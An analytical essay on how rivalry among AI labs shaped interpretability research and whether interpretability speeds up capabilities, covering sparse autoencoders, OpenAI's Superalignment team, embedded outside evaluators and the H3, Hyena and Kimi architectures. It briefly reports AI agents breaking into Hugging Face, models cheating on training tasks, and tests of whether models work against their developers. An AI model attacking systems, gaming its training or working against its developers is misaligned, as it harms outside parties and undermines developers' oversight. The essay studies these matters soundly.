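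Smaller groups had much less computing power but produced several of the best-known results. Redwood Research worked out how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, and proposed causal scrubbing as a stricter test of explanations. Conjecture, a London start-up, published an early trial of sparse autoencoders. EleutherAI, an open research group, trained the Pythia models that Cunningham's team studied. Apollo Research (2024) says it started in May 2023 and reports three interpretability papers from its first year, alongside its main work of testing models for deception. At universities, Meng's group studied how models recall facts, and Huang's group retested OpenAI's neuron descriptions.

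There was hardly a market for interpretability in 2023, so interpretability groups competed for staff, attention and funding more than for customers. But Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind competed to attract customers to their models, and the money and computing power for interpretability came out of the same budgets as those models.

### Two races

When Amodei writes of "a race between interpretability and model intelligence", he means that tools for inspecting models need to arrive before models become overwhelmingly powerful. This race is different from the rivalry between labs, because companies could share every interpretability result and still get the tools too late.

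Competition, however, affects both sides of Amodei's race. Suppose that, at the present pace, reliable tools are three years away and the models that make them necessary are four years away (the numbers are invented). The tools then arrive a year early. If competition speeds up both kinds of research by 50%, the tools take two years and the models about 2.7, so the tools still come first. But if it doubles the speed of model development and speeds up interpretability by only 50%, both arrive after two years. Showing that competition speeds up interpretability is therefore not enough to show that competition helps.

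Amodei wants companies to compete harder on interpretability, but he also wants export controls on chips to keep China behind in AI. He thinks a lead of one or two years would let the United States and its allies use some of that time to get interpretability ready. If the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time, he expects that geopolitical pressure would make any slowdown essentially impossible. The same reasoning presumably applies to companies. A company with a comfortable lead can more easily hold back a model while its interpretability team finishes a check than a company that is level with its rivals.

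### Amodei's challenge and Leike's doubts

In the same essay, Amodei encouraged DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use it commercially to create a "unique advantage", especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions, and that competitors who didn't want that to happen should invest more too.

He instead uses the phrase "race to the top" for what a disclosure law could achieve. He would like the law to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and everyone could see which of them were behaving more responsibly.

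Commercial and reputational incentives conflict over whether a company should share its interpretability tools. A commercial advantage lasts only until rivals copy it, which is a reason to keep the best tools private, but a company that wants a good reputation has a reason to show them. Disclosure looks better for safety, because a dangerous model could come from any of the companies. However, disclosure depends on a law or a strong habit of sharing, while the commercial incentive for secrecy exists without either.

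It is hard to tell whether Amodei's challenge worked. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* that by September 2026 every frontier lab had a team trying to figure out what its own AI was doing. But DeepMind and OpenAI had been doing such research for years before Amodei wrote, so he can't claim much credit for theirs.

Competition for researchers is easier to see. Anthropic's April 2024 update listed its open roles above its research notes and said that anyone excited by the work should apply. Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of a paper on sparse autoencoders that came out a month before Anthropic's in 2023, helped write that update's summary of other groups' research. Researchers outside the big companies can therefore expect good public work to lead to a job, which encourages them to do it. But when Cunningham joined Anthropic, a team that had been checking the company's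 idea from outside lost its paper's first author.

Leike gave Filan a more cautious defence of having several labs. People are more sceptical of results from another lab, so when every lab tries to solve the problem for itself, the labs are less likely to share the same mistaken view. But people also tend to reject good methods because someone else invented them, and the labs risk duplicating each other's work. Leike thought there was a case for putting all the alignment researchers in one place. The researchers were at competing companies because those companies were the main funders, and he did not think this was a good arrangement.

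He also explained that the companies paid because training models on human ratings of their answers, which had started as alignment research, had made the models much more valuable commercially. This made more research of that kind attractive. On this account, competing labs reliably fund safety work that improves the product. They have less reason to fund interpretability that would only help an auditor, unless customers, regulators or their own staff ask for it.

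Some duplication of research is worthwhile. If one team has a 40% chance of solving a problem in a year, two independent teams have a 64% chance that at least one will succeed (1 − 0.6²), and three have about 78%. In this invented example, each extra team adds less than the one before. The calculation holds only if the teams fail for unrelated reasons. If all three use the same method and it has a basic flaw, the third team adds almost nothing.

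In 2023 the labs tried different approaches. OpenAI automated the labelling of neurons, which Leike said other labs hadn't emphasised as much. Anthropic worked on separating overlapping features, Redwood on testing explanations strictly, and DeepMind on whether the methods for finding circuits still worked in a large model. This is roughly the variety one would hope for from competition, but a year later most of these labs were working on sparse autoencoders.

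### How three labs came to scale one method

The sequence of publications was as follows:

| Date | Group | Where it applied sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Lee Sharkey and others at Conjecture | Mainly artificial data with known features |
| September 2023 | Hoagy Cunningham and others, including Sharkey | Small open models from EleutherAI |
| October 2023 | Anthropic | A one-layer transformer |
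| May 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 |
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2, an open model family |

Amodei writes that Anthropic discovered the value of sparse autoencoders "in parallel with others", but the groups were not fully independent. Sharkey worked on both of the earliest projects, and Conjecture's report had been public for ten months when Anthropic's paper came out. All the groups were responding to a problem Anthropic had described in September 2022 in "Toy Models of Superposition", and the technique, as Amodei says, already existed in signal processing. When a widely read paper describes a problem and a known tool fits it, several groups are likely to try the tool at about the same time, whether or not they are rivals.

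Rivalry is a more plausible explanation for how fast the method reached large models. Anthropic went from the one-layer transformer to a model several orders of magnitude larger between October 2023 and May 2024, according to its *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*. OpenAI published its results on GPT-4 about two weeks later. Training a dictionary of 16 million features takes longer than that, so OpenAI must have been doing similar work for months. It may have hurried to publish, but it can't have started the work because of Anthropic's May paper.

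Two teams reached the central finding in 2023, which made it more credible. They studied different models and rated the features in different ways, and both found that features were easier to understand than the units they started from. The result therefore did not depend on one model or one rater.

Teams that all use sparse autoencoders can't learn much about the method's faults from agreeing with each other. The most damaging evidence against it came from comparisons with simpler methods. In March 2025 DeepMind reported that a plain linear probe detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoder features did. This is some of the best evidence against the worry that companies publish only what flatters them. DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024 on the method and had given away a large set of autoencoders, so it had good reason to want a different result.

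Several groups were working on the same method, sparse autoencoders. In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda described them as his team's current focus at DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI were training larger and larger ones, and one of Apollo's three interpretability papers presented a better way to train them. Apollo had no chatbot to sell, which suggests that commercial rivalry was not the main cause. In a field of about 50 full-time jobs, people read the same papers and talk to each other, and this method looked like the best available answer to a problem that had slowed their work for years.

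Sharing may also have worsened the crowding around autoencoders. Once DeepMind had released hundreds of trained ones, a student could download one and start work the same day, while someone with a different idea had to build their own tools first.

The labs show little sign here of the bias against outside inventions that worried Leike. In June 2024 Anthropic published an investigation of the gated autoencoder, which DeepMind had proposed that spring, and the TopK design, which OpenAI had used in its work on GPT-4. Cunningham's team had adopted OpenAI's scoring method within four months of its release. Nanda drew on Anthropic's steering experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in his December 2025 case for changing his own team's direction, which he summarised in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

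Competition for attention probably affected which results people heard about. Amodei's most memorable example is "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude in which Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, so that the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This vividly shows that a feature influences what a model writes, but it doesn't show how much of the model's computation the features miss, which matters far more to an auditor.

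Anthropic also published duller material, which suggests it wasn't interested only in impressing people. In its April 2024 update, it gave other teams a detailed recipe for training sparse autoencoders, including the learning rate, and listed where the recipe needed work. It warned that the score it used to compare autoencoders was an imperfect guide to how useful the features were, and asked readers to treat the notes like preliminary results that a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

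### The end of Superalignment

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Sutskever and Leike had resigned that week, and the company moved the remaining 25 or so people to other groups.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. It got a much smaller share through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, they said, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budget meetings. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

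The promise had been vague from the start. OpenAI had offered "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", and one of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate this. If the company had secured 100 units by July 2023, the promise might have meant 20 units a year, or 80 in all, or it might have meant 5 units a year, or 20 in all. It might also have allowed 1 or 2 units a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth, in which case OpenAI could have given the team very little for years without technically breaking its word.

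Rivalry with other companies was probably one cause of the shortage. When Leike resigned, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A year earlier, Filan had asked him why alignment's share was 20% and not 80%. Leike answered that with a much larger share, people might doubt that OpenAI could still train leading models.

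But the company's internal politics also mattered. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with the board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems got worse after this, because it had lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the shortage had been there from the beginning. All of them spoke anonymously, and some feared losing their equity. The case shows how much a research programme inside a company can depend on one senior ally, but it can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had had no competitors.

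Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented the change as a different view of safety, one that emphasized testing the models the company was developing more than theoretical work about future ones. DeepMind later moved in a similar direction without closing its team. It formed an applied interpretability group, which *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is Hiring* describes as focused on using model internals to make models safer in production. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that DeepMind's safety team as a whole now concentrated more on "landing things in production".

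This kind of work has the advantage of reaching the models people use, but each company's product schedule then influences which questions get answered. Still, DeepMind's interpretability team gave scientific reasons for its change of direction, including the poor results of sparse autoencoders, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole change to commercial pressure.

OpenAI kept publishing interpretability research after it disbanded the Superalignment team. The GPT-4 dictionary came out less than a month later, in June 2024, and the work on networks with few connections followed in November 2025. Several people behind the 2023 neuron experiment left OpenAI, including Jeff Wu, who went to Anthropic, William Saunders, who went to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Nick Cammarata, who went to Goodfire. Having several employers gives the field some protection. When one loses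 interest, the others can hire its researchers, although those researchers can't take its computing power or private models with them.

### What rivals share and what they keep

The best example of cooperation is the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Its 29 authors listed affiliations including Anthropic, DeepMind, Apollo, EleutherAI, Goodfire and more than half a dozen universities, but not OpenAI. Apollo combined their views on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Sharkey and colleagues note that the review doesn't necessarily represent the view of any one author or employer, so it was cooperation between researchers more than between companies. Even so, people at rival companies publicly agreed on a long list of things their methods could not yet do, which makes it harder for any one company to exaggerate its progress.

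Researchers have also shared tools. In December 2025 DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a successor to its 2024 autoencoders and, according to VandeHei and Allen, the largest open set of such tools so far. Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability* describes how outsiders can use a programming notebook and the website Neuronpedia to apply Anthropic's method for tracing how a model reaches an answer. Nanda has also trained about 50 researchers through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*. Many of them presumably work outside DeepMind, so the company is helping to train its rivals' staff.

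Amodei says that academics can study many parts of interpretability without huge computing resources, but training a big dictionary of features requires them. A company that releases its dictionaries therefore greatly helps people outside the large companies, who can use them without repeating the training.

Companies don't share their best models. A researcher can apply Anthropic's tracing method to an open model, but can't repeat Anthropic's experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku unless Anthropic grants access to the weights. The same is true of DeepMind's study of how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. Outsiders can therefore check whether a method works in general, but they have to trust the company's findings about its own models.

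Some interpretability work requires a model's training data as well as its weights. In September 2026 Ai2, a non-profit institute that publishes both, described a project by Goodfire on one of its models. Goodfire predicted how a stage of training would change the model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples, and tested fixes that kept the benefits of the training. Goodfire needed access to the training examples, which outsiders don't get from companies that release only a model's weights. Companies with closed models release neither the weights nor the training data.

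Companies have reasons other than rivalry to keep models closed, including fear of misuse. Whatever the motive, secrecy makes it harder for outside researchers to check claims about a model. OpenAI published its neuron descriptions for GPT-2 XL, an old model that anyone can download, and within months Huang's team had shown that the best-scoring descriptions were often unreliable. If OpenAI had described the neurons of GPT-4 and kept the model private, its own scores would have been almost the only evidence of whether the descriptions were accurate.

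### OpenAI and Goodfire

By the autumn of 2026, one of OpenAI's most direct ways to get better interpretability was through Goodfire, a company that its main rival, Anthropic, had helped to fund. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times and considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable on its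 own.

News of the talks came out on 16 November, the same day that OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo, METR and the non-profit Transluce as the four outside organisations that would work inside the company.

This arrangement had started with something close to a race to the top, in which one company's public promise seems to have drawn a matching promise from its rival. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that in September leaders of the main AI companies called for slower AI development, with placing outside evaluators inside the companies as the first step. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and that Altman responded by promising the same at OpenAI. No law required either company to do this.

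Two months later, OpenAI delivered less than that. Mowshowitz thought the four organisations were good choices but argued that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. Assessors get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, chosen to suit each assessment. OpenAI had also fallen short of its 20% computing pledge in 2023, but it took ten months and six anonymous sources for outsiders to find that out. This time, they could compare the promise with published terms within days.

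The assessors' terms also differ. Apollo is sending six people for four months to test claims such as whether training rewarded a model for working against its developers. It will publish two reports, from which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

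This contract work may well be useful. Few outsiders have ever been able to study the internals of a leading model during training, and a company that works with several developers can share methods between them as far as its contracts allow. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, that sharing would probably have ended, and other developers would have lost a supplier. Goodfire might also have published less. Its neuron studies used open models from Alibaba, which is why other researchers could recount the neurons and correct some of its figures.

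Goodfire is less well placed to judge independently, because it works for a customer that recently considered buying it, and one of its investors competes with that customer. OpenAI has at least recognised the problem, since its rules for the programme include sections on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. Leike said in 2023 that his own team could not audit OpenAI because it belonged to OpenAI. He thought people easily convince themselves of things they have an incentive to believe. An assessor that hopes for more contracts has a similar but weaker incentive.

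The episode is some evidence that competition can make a company willing to pay more for interpretability, but rivalry with Anthropic may not have been the reason. OpenAI approached Goodfire while investigating its own security breaches, and a company with no competitors would also want to know why its agents had attacked someone. Goodfire began its September paper on detecting models that cheat with the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that it saw the same demand.

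### How to separate rivalry from money and better models

Interpretability has grown a lot since 2023, but so have AI companies' budgets, the abilities of the models that help with the research, and the number of serious incidents to explain. Any of these could account for the growth, and a few kinds of evidence would help show which of them did.

Interpretability's share of spending would be more informative than the total. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's research computing grows from 100 units to 1,000, and the part for interpretability grows from 2 to 15. The interpretability team has more than seven times as much computing, but its share has fallen from 2% to 1.5%. The larger overall budget explains all of the team's growth. If rivalry were pushing companies to take interpretability more seriously, we would expect the share to rise. The companies could settle this by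 publishing staff numbers and computing budgets every year, with clear definitions, because a percentage means little without them, as the 20% promise shows.

The timing of hiring would also help distinguish these explanations. If rivalry matters, companies should hire more interpretability researchers soon after a competitor publishes a strong result. If incidents or money matter more, hiring should instead follow incidents or new investment. Anthropic's ten hires in 2023 fit several of these explanations, because there was both a boom in AI investment and promising research that year.

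Non-profits and universities that don't sell AI models can be compared with the companies. They had access to much of the same published work and, later, to the same AI assistants, but they had less to gain from beating a commercial rival. If they changed topics at the same times as the companies did, the ideas themselves probably caused the change. Apollo's early work on sparse autoencoders is some evidence for this. The comparison is rough because researchers at these groups also want to impress funders and future employers.

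To measure the effect of better models, researchers could rerun OpenAI's 2023 neuron experiment with a 2026 model in place of GPT-4. If the neuron descriptions improved greatly, some of the field's progress would be a by-product of the race to build more capable AI. That would count in favour of the race, but only partly, because the race also produces larger models to explain.

It is hardest to measure whether competition makes companies less honest, so that they publish results that fail more often when others check them. Researchers could collect published claims about open and closed models and record how many of them an independent team had tried to repeat, and how many held up. For closed models, independent teams will usually have tried to repeat almost none of the claims.

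Rivals could also check each other's models directly, and each would have a strong incentive to find faults. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had earlier come close to agreeing to do this. Under such an agreement, one company could plant faults in its models and give the other's interpretability team access to the internals. They could then count how many faults that team found that the company's own team had missed.

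## Does interpretability research also speed up AI capabilities?

People who understand how a machine works can usually improve it, so research that explains neural networks might also help companies build more powerful ones. When the research was meant to improve safety, this side effect is called capability spillover. In late 2022 and early 2023, academics used findings about induction heads to design alternatives to attention. Designs of the same general kind now replace most of the attention in some very large models, though it is much less clear that this is due to interpretability research.

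### The case for caution

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, supported interpretability research but didn't think all of it should stay public indefinitely. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would make AI much more capable, and he thought it needed to grow, which secrecy would hinder. But if researchers ever understood models well enough to make a real difference to safety, he expected them to stumble on serious capability improvements first, so they would have to start working in private before then. He thought it was much more important to stop publishing research that openly aims at more capable AI.

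Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan looked at the problem in more detail in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). They described three ways in which the research could increase capabilities:

- An attempt to make a network easier to understand might also make it better. They knew of no case where this had happened.
- A finding might give someone else an idea for a better design. They knew of two papers that cited the research on induction heads as a core motivation.
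- Tools might let developers work faster. A developer who could reliably see whether a model had learned a concept would need fewer rounds of training to teach it.

Hobbhahn and Chan thought a tool's usefulness for capabilities was probably proportional to its usefulness for safety. If so, the lack of harm up to 2023 was not very reassuring, because the tools had not done much for safety either.

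They also pointed out that nobody can take back a publication, and that a few findings matter far more than the rest. Someone who has published five minor results without causing harm can't conclude that a major one will be harmless too.

### Whether to publish, and to whom

The case for publishing is that making AI safe probably requires many people to build on each other's work. Newcomers can't build on documents that circulate only among insiders. Authors who expect strangers to check their results take more care, and young researchers need publications to get jobs. Hobbhahn and Chan considered publication clearly good unless it helped capabilities more than safety.

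They recommended choosing the audience to suit the finding. A researcher can send a private document to a few trusted people, post on a forum where many readers care about safety, put a paper online for academics, or submit it to a conference. Each option reaches more people than the one before, and a larger share of them care mainly about capabilities. Fundamental insights into how networks work carry the most risk, methods for detecting something inside a model carry less, and a description of one more circuit carries very little. Findings can still spread beyond their intended audience. Nanda's work on grokking spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

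Soares preferred a network of people from different organisations who would share everything with each other and promise not to use it to advance capabilities. Lucius Bushnaq, one of the researchers whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected, wanted the field to get used to confidentiality agreements early, even if they relied only on honour. He feared that building this trust later would take time when there was least to spare.

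Nanda strongly opposed secrecy. He thought choosing what to research mattered more than choosing whom to share it with, since research that would do harm if published was usually not worth doing. Casper made a similar point about risky work in general, and doubted that mechanistic interpretability was the main concern. He pointed out that training models on human ratings was already changing the world.

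A commenter on Soares's post argued that people underestimate the harm done by secrecy if they imagine that one big insight will solve interpretability. If progress depends on good software, the commenter wrote, that software needs thousands of users who complain, fix small errors and add options, as the standard programming libraries for AI had. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if it meant having tools that let everyone look inside their models.

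Whether that is a good trade depends on how much publication speeds up each side. Take again the invented case in which reliable tools are three years away and the models that make them necessary are four years away. If open publication makes interpretability research 20% faster, the tools take two and a half years. The one-year margin then grows as long as publication speeds up capabilities by less than about 14%, the point at which the models would take three and a half years. An ordinary paper about one circuit would speed up capabilities by far less than that, but a complete theory of how language models work might speed them up that much.

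### From induction heads to H3

An attention head compares each token with every earlier one, so a text 32 times as long needs about 1,000 times as many comparisons. A state-space model avoids this by keeping a running summary of fixed size, called the state. At every token it updates the state x with the new input u, using two tables of learned weights, A and B:

xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ

The computation these models need to process a text grows only slightly faster than the text's length. By 2022 they did very well on audio but were clearly worse than transformers at language.

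In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) drew on research on induction heads to find out what was missing. Olsson and colleagues had argued that these heads, which continue repeated patterns, account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from context. Fu's team gave small models two tests of this ability. In the induction head test, a special token appears in a sequence and again at the end, and the model has to name the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by "a", and has to answer "2".

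The existing state-space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, failed to master either test. The team concluded that they lacked two abilities, which were remembering what came after a particular token and comparing tokens far apart in the text. It then designed a layer called H3 to provide both. H3 combines a short memory, which holds the last few tokens, with a long one, and uses multiplication to control what enters and leaves the long memory. A simplified version with a single key, "a", works like this:

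| Token | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 | d | 1 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the previous token "a"? (1 = yes) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number let into the long memory | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long memory | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Output, if the current token is "a" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A real layer does this for many keys in parallel. The short memory works much like the first of the two heads in an induction circuit, which records what came before each token.

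H3 solved both tests almost perfectly. The team also trained larger models, with about 125 million parameters, on ordinary web text, where a lower perplexity is better:

| Design | Induction head test | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5% | 25% | – |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
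| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

H3 closed nearly 90% of the gap between the better of the older designs and the transformer. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, calls it the first model of its kind to close most of the gap. H3's result is good evidence that the tests measured something important. They were not a perfect guide, though, because Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tests but better on real text.

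When the team kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest, perplexity fell to 19.6, one point better than the transformer. These hybrids also did better than transformers of the same size at up to 2.7 billion parameters, and generated text 2.4 times as fast. But Gated State Spaces, an older design that had barely beaten guessing on the induction head test, reached 19.8 when it too had two attention layers to handle recall. So the lesson from interpretability made a large difference to models without attention but very little difference to hybrids.

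Interpretability gave Fu's team a diagnosis and a way to measure progress. It did not provide the rest of the design, which drew on an older idea called linear attention, or the new algorithm that made H3 fast on modern chips. Researchers had also used associative recall as a test long before anyone described induction heads.

Two months later, in *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3 into a design without attention. They made the induction and recall tests harder, for example by enlarging the vocabulary, and used them to choose between versions of the design. On the hardest tests, with texts of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens, Hyena was more than 50 percentage points more accurate than state-space models and similar designs. At 335 million parameters, it matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation. A Hyena layer ran twice as fast as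 highly optimised attention on texts of about 8,000 tokens, and 100 times as fast on texts of 64,000.

Poli's team thanked interpretability researchers for work without which Hyena "would not have been possible", including a study of grokking by Nanda and colleagues. Two months later, Nanda wrote that he would be pretty surprised if his grokking work proved directly useful for capabilities. The acknowledgement doesn't prove him wrong, but it shows how hard it is for researchers to foresee whom their work will inspire.

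### What became of these designs

Neither H3 nor Hyena replaced the transformer. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about the two papers, said that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art, but that the example was a reason to take the risks of publishing more seriously. Chan disagreed in a comment, saying that the case should hardly change anyone's mind because he knew of no capability gain from interpretability that had lasted as models got bigger.

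This type of architecture has done better than the post's author expected. Mamba, a state-space model from December 2023 that Tri Dao of the H3 team co-developed, can store or forget information depending on the input. Its developers again used an induction test. Companies then combined Mamba and similar layers with ordinary attention.

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, uses a layer called Kimi Delta Attention. Suppose the text in the H3 example later changed "a" to 5. A memory that only adds would hold 2 + 5 = 7. Kimi Delta Attention looks up the value stored under "a", which is 2, and adds only the difference, 3, to get the correct value of 5. It also lets old information fade, at a different rate for each row of the memory.

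Moonshot first used this layer in Kimi Linear, with one layer of full attention for every three of the new kind, so only a quarter of the layers have to keep a record that grows with the text. In July 2026 the company released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes it as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear and by far the largest open-weight model at the time. In November, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) described another model that had adopted the layer. In tests on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, its developers found that the layer lowered loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points compared with Gated DeltaNet, an earlier relative.

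Chan's point about scale therefore no longer holds for this family of designs. But most of these gains can't be traced to interpretability. The idea of storing only the difference comes from a 2021 paper on linear attention that predates the research on induction heads. The AliceAI team chose its layer by trial and error, training models both ways and comparing the results. According to Kimi's launch post for K3 (2026), the model turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2, but this figure covers every change to the design, the training and the data.

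Later training also matters a lot. According to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), Moonshot built K3.1 Pro in October by training K3 further, without changing its size or repeating the initial training on text. The model's score on an index of benchmarks rose from about 44 to 55.

The hybrids also kept attention, which H3 and Hyena were supposed to make unnecessary. *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) notes that Kimi Linear outperforms full attention but still needs some full-attention layers to move information across the whole text. A fixed-size state eventually fills up, so it loses details when the text is long enough. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in hybrids, ordinary attention looks up the information, while the newer layers help determine what to look for.

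The habit of testing new designs on recall may be what has lasted best from 2022. *Zoology* (2023), on how to measure and improve recall in efficient language models, cites H3, Hyena and the research on induction heads, and researchers working on hybrids still cite *Zoology*. A good test can save developers from training large models that would not work, but nobody has measured how much training this one saved.

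### How reassuring is the record?

H3 and Hyena were critics' best examples in 2023 and are still the best documented. If interpretability were a major source of capability gains, the list would probably be longer by now. Hobbhahn and Chan thought most advances had come from broad insights combined with trial and error, and the record since then has not clearly contradicted them.

Making a model easier to understand can make it worse. OpenAI's models with few connections, for example, need far more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability. Casper considered this kind of trade-off typical and saw it as a reason to publish.

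Some gains have come from looking inside models without getting close to a full explanation of them. Researchers noticed that attention heads put a lot of weight on the first few tokens of a text, even when those tokens mean little. Keeping these tokens in memory lets a model process very long streams of text efficiently.

The main reply to this is that the tools were too weak. Bushnaq thought the field had barely begun to understand networks, and that solving the safety problem might require enough understanding to write a language model as good as GPT-2 by hand. Someone who could do that would probably also know how to build a much better one. He thought current designs came from "not-very-educated guesswork" and were probably far from the best possible.

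This argument is plausible, but if it is right, we can't use a poor record to judge how dangerous the research is. It also applies to safety, so people who think interpretability is too weak to help developers should be equally doubtful that it can certify a model as safe today.

A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* still thought the balance between helping safety and speeding up capabilities was bad. The commenter argued that any insight can serve either purpose, but capabilities researchers will usually get to use it first because making AI safe is harder and has fewer people working on it. The commenter recommended studying narrower topics, such as what a model values, where the results would mainly help safety. Another replied that this doesn't follow, because one more way to make models more capable adds little if there are already many, whereas a workable approach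 to safety, which nobody knows how to solve, could be extremely valuable.

A commenter on Soares's post reported that trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, which could push companies to look for ideas in interpretability instead. A team planning one enormous training run has much more need of a theory that predicts what will go wrong than a team that can afford a thousand small experiments.

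### Interpretability in training

There seems to be no published case from 2025 or 2026 in which looking inside a model led to a measured gain in its general ability. In the closest cases, researchers used interpretability to trace a model's faults to its training data. Anthropic did this when Claude answered in the wrong language, and Goodfire did it with one of Ai2's models.

These cases show why it is hard to separate safety from capabilities. A model that answers in the user's language is a better product. A probe that catches a model cheating on its training tasks makes the model more honest and also stops the company from wasting computing power on rewarding the wrong behavior. Even a developer with no interest in safety would want such a tool. Hobbhahn and Chan meant this kind of benefit when they wrote about faster development, and it is probably the most likely form of spillover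 in the next few years.

Interpretability can also help people recover a dangerous ability that a developer has tried to remove, as Shone and Dunlap partly did with models that had supposedly unlearned cybersecurity. Developers need to know that their method failed. But anyone who can download such a model could try the same thing, so it makes sense to share this finding only with the narrower audiences Hobbhahn and Chan describe, at least until developers have a better method.

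### What competing labs would keep private

H3 and Hyena came from academics, who build their careers on publishing. A company that found a similar improvement could use it to train cheaper or better models, and would lose part of its lead by sharing it. The lack of published cases is therefore decent evidence about universities but much weaker evidence about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which know the most about their own models.

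Soares asked researchers to keep dangerous insights private and not to use them. A company competing with other labs benefits from keeping insights private but is at a disadvantage if it doesn't use them. If it keeps them private but uses them anyway, the result could be worse for safety than if it had published them or followed both requests. Its models would become more capable, while outside researchers would not get the understanding that might help make them safe.

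His network would face the same pressure if it included staff from competing companies. If ten member organisations decided independently, and each had a hypothetical 95% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all ten would keep it would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A breach would be hard to detect, because the companies don't publish the designs of their best models. Academics and non-profits would have less to gain from breaking such a promise.

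Anthropic has said that it treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish, and that it weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI. This is roughly what Hobbhahn and Chan recommended. But when a finding would help rivals build better models, the company has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to withhold it, and outsiders can't tell which one led to the decision. They could learn more from whether the company also refrained from using the finding.

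Secrecy at least slows the spread of an idea. Moonshot published Kimi Delta Attention, and about a year later another developer had tested it and built it into its own model. This was ordinary capabilities research, which Soares thought people should worry about first.

Goodfire's work inside OpenAI may provide better evidence, since its staff will help to monitor and debug training runs there. If they reported how many failed runs their tools prevented, or how much computing power they saved, people could measure this kind of spillover. OpenAI's competitors would also want those figures, so the company has a reason not to release them.
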